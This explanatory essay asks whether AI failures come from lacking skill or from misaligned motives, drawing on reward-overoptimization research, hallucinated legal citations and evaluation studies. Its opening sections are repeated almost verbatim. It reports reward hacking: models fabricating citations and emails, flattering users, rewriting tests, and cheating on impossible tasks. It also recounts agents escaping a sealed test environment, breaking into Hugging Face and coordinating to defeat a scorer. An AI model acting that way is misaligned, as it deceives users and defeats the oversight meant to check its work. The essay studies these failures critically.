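# Mistaking motive for skill in AI failures, and the reverse: what each error costs

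## What is the difference between a motive problem and a skill problem?

When an AI model gives a wrong answer or botches a task, its developer has to work out why before trying to fix it. Broadly, the model has a skill problem if it lacks the knowledge or ability to do better, whatever it aims at. It has a motive problem if it could have done what the developer wanted, but training left it disposed to aim at something else, such as getting a high score or pleasing the user. "Disposed" here means only that the model has a stable tendency to act in a certain way, and implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. The two problems need different fixes, but they can produce the same visible behavior.

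The distinction owes much of its current form to Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he proposed to call an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. He would still call the assistant aligned if they misunderstood an instruction, failed to foresee a side effect, or knew too little about the employer's tastes to realize that the side effect was unwelcome.

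Christiano gives the example of an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant's behavior is aligned by Christiano's definition because it was trying to do what the employer wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. Knowing everything about the employer would make the assistant better at its job, because it would buy oranges instead, but not more aligned, because its motive was already right.

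Christiano later used the narrower term "intent alignment" for this property. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he agreed that a misaligned system could be compared to a bad employee, though he was picturing a world with ten such employees for every human.

### How training shapes ability and motive together

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their abilities and their dispositions from the same process. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains it to imitate a smaller set of examples of how an assistant should respond. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable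 stand-in for what the developer wants. It often comes from a second model trained to predict human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward favors those answers too. A round of training on legal questions might therefore improve a model's legal reasoning and, through the same adjustments, make it sound more confident.

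A model's motive has to be a tendency in how the finished system behaves, and training may have produced that tendency by accident. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate a model's motive with whatever its training optimized for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to describe a human as trying to maximize reproductive fitness.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a more concrete test. It separates misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow. The paper counts a system as knowing if the harm has a cause inside the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it cannot put that cause into words. It is enough that researchers could train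 a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to detect the cause. An AI that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if it had no way to learn about the funeral. So has an agent that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

The two problems call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues list four for mistakes: improving the AI's capabilities, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically, and deploying it in stages. For misalignment, they rely on better oversight during training, and on monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails.

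### The invented precedent

A lawyer might ask an AI assistant for a precedent and get a decision that no court ever issued, complete with party names, a year and a court.

This happens often. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, profiles Damien Charlotin, whose database lists 2,334 cases involving hallucinations, the usual word for confident falsehoods from a language model. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, has again cited a fictitious case to the High Court, according to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. A prosecutor had relied on it in deciding to continue a case against a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) cites a Guardian report that traces the fictitious case to an AI answer in an internet search. The judges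 found that the error made no difference to the outcome.

There are two possible explanations for this. If the problem is skill, the assistant does not know the relevant law, and nothing in its internal state distinguishes the invented decision from a real one. If the problem is motive, the assistant registers its doubt and could have replied that it had no case to offer, but it supplies a citation anyway because training favored answers that look complete. The assistant lacks the right precedent either way, so the difference is whether it could have held back.

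Crossing the true cause with the remedy that the developer chooses gives four outcomes:

| True cause | Developer adds knowledge, ability or tools | Developer changes what training rewards, or trains for honesty or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill problem:** the assistant does not know the law and has no sign that it is inventing | Right remedy. The assistant learns the law, or searches a database, and cites real decisions | **Assumed motive.** The assistant still does not know the law, and may learn to withhold answers that it has |
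| **Motive problem:** the assistant registers its doubt and is disposed to look complete | **Missed motive.** The assistant knows more law, but still fills any gap that remains | Right remedy. The assistant replies that it has found no case |

A missed motive is the error of treating a motive problem as a skill problem, and an assumed motive is the reverse. The choice is harder than the table makes it look, because the developer has to infer from tests which row applies. One error may also do more harm than the other.

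A drop in AI errors may reveal little about its cause. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 court filings with hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he regards hallucination as mostly a technical issue. He may well be right, but a "better model" could be one that knows more law or one whose developer has stopped rewarding invention, and either would invent fewer cases. The count would also fall if lawyers learned to check their citations.

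### Incompetence that training rewarded

The blogger Ozy Brennan thinks that the AI blunders people tend to blame on low ability often come from misaligned goals. In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera picks up. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore one and every civilian was bareheaded, and the child was wearing a hat. Better aim or vision would fix the first problem but not the second, because in that case the drone hit what it was aiming at. Shah and colleagues call this second kind of fault goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but goes wrong in a new situation.

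Brennan then applies the idea to ordinary chatbots. Models invent answers because training rewards a correct guess and gives nothing for an honest "I don't know." They flatter because human raters score agreement higher than disagreement. Coding agents sometimes rewrite the tests their code is supposed to pass because training rewarded passing tests. Brennan argues that the model is capable of the better behavior in all of these cases, since it can produce the words "I don't know," disagree with people, and leave the tests alone.

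For flattery, I think the argument is hard to resist.

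## What is the difference between a motive problem and a skill problem?

When an AI model gives a wrong answer or botches a task, its developer has to work out why before trying to fix it. Broadly, the failure is either a skill problem or a motive problem. The model has a skill problem if it lacks the knowledge or ability to do better, regardless of what it is disposed to aim at. It has a motive problem if it could have done what the developer wanted, but training left it disposed to aim at something else, such as a high score or a pleased user. "Disposed" here refers only to a stable tendency to act in a certain way and implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. The two problems need different fixes, but they can look exactly alike from the outside.

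The distinction owes much of its current form to Paul Christiano, a researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he proposed calling an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He meant this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. He compared the system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned if they misunderstood an instruction, failed to foresee a side effect, or knew too little about the employer's tastes to realize that the side effect was unwelcome.

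Christiano gives an example in which an assistant believes the employer likes apples and goes out to buy some, but the employer prefers oranges. The errand fails, but the behavior is aligned on Christiano's definition because the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted and was merely wrong about what that was. Knowing everything about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned, because the motive was already good.

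Christiano later used the narrower name "intent alignment" for this property. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he accepted a comparison between a misaligned system and a bad employee, though he was picturing a world with ten such employees for every human.

### How training shapes ability and motive together

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their abilities and their dispositions from the same training process. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller set of examples of how an assistant should respond. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is a proxy reward,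 a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. It often comes from a second model trained to predict human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward inherits this preference. So training on legal questions might improve a model's legal reasoning and, through the same adjustments, strengthen its habit of sounding sure.

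A model's motive has to be something about how the finished system tends to behave, which its training may have produced by accident. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate the motive with whatever training optimized for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to describe a human as trying to maximize it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a more concrete test. It separates misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow. The paper defines knowing broadly. A system counts as knowing if the harm has a cause inside the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it cannot put that cause into words. It is enough that researchers could train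 a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to detect the cause. An AI makes a mistake if it jokes about death to someone at a funeral it had no way to learn about, or if it burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

The two problems have different remedies. Shah and colleagues list four for mistakes: improving the AI's capabilities, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions for safety, and deploying it in stages. Against misalignment, they rely on better oversight during training, and on monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails.

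### The invented precedent

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant for a precedent. The assistant gives the party names, year and court for a decision that was never issued.

Such citations reach real courts. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, profiles Damien Charlotin, whose database lists 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material, a number he considers modest. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a confident falsehood from a language model.) Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, has again cited a fictitious case to the High Court. A prosecutor had relied on the case when deciding to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) cites a Guardian report that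 traces the fictitious case to an AI answer in an internet search. The judges found that the error made no difference to the outcome.

Two stories could explain why the assistant does this. In the skill story, the assistant does not know the relevant law, and nothing in its internal state distinguishes the invented decision from a real one. In the motive story, the assistant registers its doubt and could have replied that it had no case to offer, but it supplies a citation anyway because training favored answers that look complete. The assistant lacks the right precedent in both stories, but it could have held back only in the motive story.

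Crossing the true cause with the remedy that the developer chooses gives four outcomes:

| True cause | Developer adds knowledge, ability or tools | Developer changes what training rewards, or trains for honesty or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill problem:** the assistant does not know the law and has no sign that it is inventing | Right remedy. The assistant learns the law, or searches a database, and cites real decisions | **Assumed motive.** The assistant still does not know the law, and may learn to withhold answers that it has |
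| **Motive problem:** the assistant registers its doubt and is disposed to look complete | **Missed motive.** The assistant knows more law, but still fills any gap that remains | Right remedy. The assistant replies that it has found no case |

A missed motive is the error of treating a motive problem as a skill problem, and an assumed motive is the reverse. The choice is harder than the table makes it look, because the developer has to infer from tests which row applies. The two errors also may not be equally harmful.

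It can be hard to tell what caused an improvement, as Charlotin's figures show. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 court filings with hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he regards hallucination as mostly a technical issue. He may well be right, but a "better model" could be one that knows more law or one whose developer has stopped rewarding invention, and either would invent fewer cases. The count would also fall if lawyers had learned to check their citations.

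### Incompetence that training rewarded

In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, the blogger Ozy Brennan thinks that AI blunders often come from the wrong goal, though people tend to take them as signs of low ability and some find them reassuring. Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian was bareheaded, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would help in the first case but not in the second, where the drone hit what it was aiming at. Shah and colleagues call the second kind of fault goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads it to act wrongly in a new situation.

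Brennan then applies the idea to ordinary chatbots. Models invent answers because training rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for an honest "I don't know." They flatter because human raters score agreement higher than disagreement. Coding agents sometimes rewrite the tests their code should pass, because training rewarded passing tests. Brennan argues that the model is capable of the better behavior in all of these cases. It can say "I don't know," disagree with people, and leave the tests alone.

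The case for treating flattery as a motive problem is strong. Shah and colleagues reproduce an example in which an assistant calls an argument strong when the user professes to like it and unconvincing when the user professes to dislike it. The argument and the assistant's ability to judge it are the same both times.

The argument is less convincing for invented answers, because a model that can write "I don't know" may still be unable to tell when those words are true. Brennan replies that models can work out when they are uncertain, and that internal patterns related to lying become active when they hallucinate, but gives no source for the claim about lying. A weaker claim has better support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries signals that predict its accuracy and uncertainty. Such a signal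 might already count as knowing on Shah and colleagues' generous test, but not on a stricter one, because a signal that researchers can read may have little influence on what the model writes.

One reader of Brennan's post objected that if a company chooses training that rewards confident guessing because users like confident answers, then the model is doing what the company wanted and the company is at fault. This seems a fair point about blame, but it matters less for the repair, since the developer would still have to change what training rewards. Brennan also grants that some blunders are failures of understanding. For example, a coding agent may be sincerely trying to help but not understand that the user wanted to keep certain files.

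### Where the line blurs

Many failures are both motive and skill problems. Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, describe in detail how this happens when models invent facts.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining. Producing only true statements is, in a sense, harder than recognizing them. A freshly pretrained model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, minus some correction terms that are small in the cases that matter here. The classifier can do well on facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but nobody can infer one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly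 once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate. Much the same is true of the name and number of an obscure court decision.

That much is a matter of skill, but the later stages of training bring in motive. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts, so developers who tune their models for such tests end up with models that guess.

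One small demonstration shows both problems. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The skill problem is that the model lacked the date, which no change of motive would supply. The motive problem is that it guessed despite the instruction. Teaching it this one birthday would fix the error but not the habit of guessing.

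Part of the skill problem may be permanent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. This means a model can't always give the right answer, but it can still avoid stating falsehoods. A model that always replied "I don't know" would state none, as Kalai and colleagues observe, though it would be useless.

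Other failures are hard to classify as either motive or skill problems. Researchers at Anthropic split the errors of leading reasoning models into a systematic part and an incoherent part that varies from one attempt to the next. As tasks got harder and reasoning got longer, incoherence made up more of the error. An error that changes with every attempt is poor evidence of a stable disposition, but a systematic error doesn't prove one either, since a model can be consistently wrong about the law because it doesn't know the law. Observers can also classify the same failure differently. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* counts sloppy work and overselling as examples of misalignment, but another observer might attribute at least the sloppiness to lack of skill.

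Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He also thinks it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it is so limited that it cannot recognize its operator or communicate with them. A critic later raised a problem with the apples case too. A system that infers what people want by watching how they behave may end up pursuing something nobody wants if it starts from bad assumptions about human behavior. The critic suspected that whether such a system is trying to help but wrong about the details, or is pursuing the wrong goal, depends on how an observer chooses to interpret it.

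The definition also drew an objection about priorities, because Christiano had described many of the problems it leaves out as much less urgent. One commenter on his post agreed that separating motive from competence helps break up a large problem, but denied that the urgent problems all concern motive. An AI that sincerely wants to help could, at people's own request, produce moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive, or give people new powers faster than their judgment can adapt. A defender of the split answered that a well-motivated system would easily realize that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible steps until they do. The commenter replied that actually helping is much harder than realizing this. Christiano partly agreed, writing that a definition is a bad tool for ranking research and that he did not find it obvious that alignment should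 come ahead of these other problems.

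## What does more capability do to a model with the wrong motive?

A developer who misses a motive problem will usually try to make the model more capable, with a bigger network, longer training or better tools. The extra ability then serves whatever aims the model already had. This is sometimes harmless and occasionally helpful, but it can also make the failure worse, and researchers understand fairly well how that happens.

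### How a stronger model finds the gap

Developers pick a proxy reward that agrees with their real goal on the behavior they have seen. For example, good answers are often longer than bad ones, so a scoring system that gives credit for length will rank most ordinary answers sensibly. The proxy fails when a model can produce answers unlike the ones the developers had in mind, because some of those are bad but score well.

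*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts this in a formula. For a prompt x and an answer z, the reward is

r(x, z) = α q(x, z) + (1 − α) s(x, z)

Here q is how acceptable the answer really is, and s is a spurious feature that the training data happened to reward. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what the developer wants.

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where α is 0.7, q is an answer's real quality and s is how complete it looks. A lawyer asks for a memo on a point that no court has decided. A weak model can write an honest memo that admits the gap (q = 0.9, s = 0.2) or a clumsy one that hides it (q = 0.3, s = 0.5). The honest memo earns 0.69 and the clumsy one 0.36, so training favors honesty. A stronger model can also write a polished memo that hides the gap behind fluent prose and loosely related cases (q = 0.6, s = 1.0). This memo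 earns 0.72, so training now favors hiding the gap, even though the reward formula hasn't changed and the model has only become a better writer. The developer sees the score rise from 0.69 to 0.72 while real quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimize a proxy before the real goal suffers. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores answers) and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

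They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

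- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α (not the weight from the memo example) sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly losses offset that gain. Both depend on the proxy.

For an example, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers that make the arithmetic easy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where the true score is α²/4β = 1. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the number of answers needed to reach each point:

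| Answers sampled (n), roughly | KL divergence | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers is therefore no better than picking the best of 6, and picking the best of 24 million gives no gain at all. The proxy score rises throughout the table. Under reinforcement learning, the curve has the same general shape and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

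Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions against a run with n up to 60,000.

Results on individual questions are messier than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge." Out of 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score below zero. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score was slightly above the sponge's. A person would probably have preferred the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

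Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain why the true score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). If the two variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is real on average, so the expected true score keeps rising as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers drifting outside the range the proxy was trained on, as when an answer is already long enough and making it longer adds nothing.

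This work used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but later studies have found much the same thing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) studied newer methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement learning curve still fit well, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

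Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added what the 2022 paper lacked, a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization buys nothing and risks the decline. This is a harsh rule for developers. Doubling the safe K means squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, and the best achievable gain then goes up by only about 41%.

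They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm fit the smallest proxy's results about as well, so it is more certain that returns diminish steeply than that they follow this exact formula.

### Optimization pressure and capability

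All these curves plot optimization pressure, meaning how hard someone has searched for a high proxy score, not capability. In best-of-n sampling, the same model writes every answer, so it is no more capable at the 22,000th than at the first. KL divergence is also not a universal measure of pressure. Reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar result, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods.

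In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the capability of small reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings: highway traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward, then trained agents on the proxies and graded them on the true rewards. They varied capability mostly by changing the number of parameters, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the setting. As a check, they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

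In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car trying to join a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. The average speed went up because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered the merging ones, no longer had to brake. But the average commute got much worse, because the stopped car never finished its trip.

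For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as agents grew more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different strategy, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks on the traffic task would have seen cars merging smoothly and had little reason to expect larger ones to behave differently.

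The kind of mistake in the proxy seems to matter. Four of the nine proxies included the right ingredients but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of those led to a drop. Another four measured something different from the real goal, such as speed instead of commute time, and three of those led to a drop. The ninth measured the right sort of thing over too small an area, and it also led to a drop. Nine cases are far too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that pursues a badly weighted version of the right goal still achieves part of it.

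In Riverraid, the counterexample, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer, passed more checkpoints and so scored more points. The proxy was wrong, but flying well increased both the proxy reward and the true reward. With the other Riverraid proxy, larger networks did no harm either, but longer training eventually did.

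The language model experiment was more reassuring about size. Gao and colleagues ran the same optimization on models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model in both cases. The gap between proxy and true scores was also nearly the same, though the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster.

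These results are compatible. In the traffic task, greater capability made possible a terrible strategy that the smaller networks had not found. In the language task, both models may have been able to use much the same exploits, such as padding an answer, so size made little difference. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its scorer. They cautioned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

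### What recent models do

Current models can try to manipulate a scorer, but they are harder to compare than the toy agents because each new release changes the model's size, data and training methods at once.

In its system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test made of impossible coding tasks. No honest solution exists, so the model can either admit that or cheat. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview cheated less often than all its earlier models, with and without an instruction not to, though it calls the rates only "slightly lower." *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives these figures alongside those for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and figures for a second test in which the model operates a computer through its screen:

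| Test | Instruction | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Do not cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer tasks | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer tasks | Do not cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

In a typical computer task, a user asks the model to forward an email that does not exist. The model should tell the user the email is missing, but a model that cheats writes a fake one and forwards that.

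The model cheated on 20% of tasks after being plainly told not to. Redwood Research describes this rate as similar to prior models' and finds it alarming, since Anthropic was presumably trying to lower it. That description understates the drop from Opus 4.6, which cheated nearly twice as often under the same instruction. But the worry is fair, because the model still cheated this often even with what Anthropic calls "dramatically increased capabilities."

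Redwood Research also doubts that a fixed set of tests can show a trend. In its experience, models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit moves with each release. A test that was hard for one model may be easy for the next, which then looks better behaved. This objection has less force against impossible tasks, which stay out of reach of even the most capable model. Redwood's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that developers work to improve the particular numbers they publish, and those improvements may not carry over to other work. Redwood saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some very hard tasks without a clear automatic grader.

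The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a trend across developers in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). It used hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. AISI counted any attempt to break the rules as cheating, whether or not it worked. It tested five models with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

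All five models AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are minimums, because AISI relied on an automated monitor that may have missed some attempts.

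AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability, and concluded that how a developer trains a model has a lot to do with how often it cheats. This is evidence against the simple claim that smarter models cheat more. But harm could still increase, because it depends on how often a model tries to cheat, how often it succeeds and how much damage each success does. AISI points out that more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to catch, even if they try no more often. A new model that tried half as often as the old one, but whose attempts succeeded three times as often, would produce 50% more successful cheats.

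In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### The Hugging Face incident

A similar attempt at OpenAI did succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Agents (copies of a model working on their own with tools) got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

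OpenAI concluded that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. The agents rarely gave up on a task. Customers would usually want this, since hard problems take many attempts. But no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. An agent that keeps going after it runs out of legitimate approaches can only try illegitimate ones. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board they used to coordinate. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

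OpenAI traced part of the disposition to training. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. As in the memo example, a less able agent could not have reached the original, so training would never have rewarded it for copying.

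OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most were not involved.

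OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded more specifically that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they didn't expect to find a legitimate solution and wanted a way to get a passing score without one.

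They had already worked out how to produce the strings that counted as proof of success, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the strings honestly. The attack grew out of their effort to pass that check. OpenAI had never built it, so the cheat they already had would have worked.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents given an impossible task recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway, partly because they expected it to help the other agents. It is hard to call this a skill problem. More ability would not have made the task possible, but the agents could have stopped and reported failure. Without a change in motive, more ability would have made them better at the attack.

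The incident is weaker evidence about capability itself. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and the research model differed from other models in more than ability. Persistence is also partly a disposition, since a model capable of working for days could still be inclined to stop when it runs out of permitted options.

### When capability helps

Some failures go away as models improve. Anthropic saw gains on nearly all of its safety measures with Mythos Preview, and credits both its changes to training and the model's "increased capacity for discernment." Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed, but better discernment plausibly helped, because a model that understands a request better has fewer ways to get it wrong.

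More capability helps when the failure came from a misunderstanding. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to label an entry that did not exist in a list of software issues, the model sometimes created the entry and then labeled it. A model might do this because it misjudges what the user would accept. If so, the failure is a skill problem, and better judgment is the right remedy.

More capability can also help when a model is already disposed to follow instructions and is given clear ones. Telling the models not to cheat cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding tasks by almost half, but Opus 4.6's by only a sixth. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that surround its models in its products could reduce their tendency to break into systems during the same hacking test more than a hundredfold. The models themselves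 were unchanged, so their good behavior may depend on the instructions being there.

Better understanding helps much less when a model already understands the rules and goes ahead anyway, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Training that rewards successful cheating will tend to produce more cheating, however well the model can explain the rules.

Developers can also add capability to the scorer. When Gao and colleagues used larger proxy reward models, β shrank smoothly, so the true score peaked higher and the losses took longer to offset the gains. A larger scorer takes more computing power, as other increases in capability do, but it is a remedy for a motive problem because it changes what training rewards.

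## Why are a capable model's misaligned failures harder to notice?

A scorer can only reward what it can detect. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model gains little by making a bad proof look good. Legal memos and research reports are harder to check. Someone grading a memo might have ten minutes and no way to tell whether the model read every relevant case. If careless work gets the same mark as careful work, training doesn't favor being careful, which usually takes more effort.

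### The gap between apparent and real quality

Apparent quality is how good a piece of work seems to whoever grades it. Real quality is how good a thorough check would show it to be. The gap is apparent quality minus real quality.

Suppose a developer sets a research task with ten parts, each worth one point. The grader can test six of the parts directly but has to rely on the model's write-up for the other four. A weak model finishes some of the work and describes it clumsily. A stronger model finishes everything the grader can test, does no better on the rest, and writes a much more convincing report:

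| | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Testable parts finished (of 6) | 3 | 6 |
| Other parts finished (of 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Other parts the grader believes finished (of 4) | 2 | 4 |
| Real quality | 4 | 7 |
| Apparent quality | 5 | 10 |
| Gap | 1 | 3 |

Real quality rose by three points and apparent quality by five, so the gap between them widened. This is harder to spot than in the memo example in the previous section, where real quality fell as the score rose. Here the developer is right that the new model is better and only overestimates by how much.

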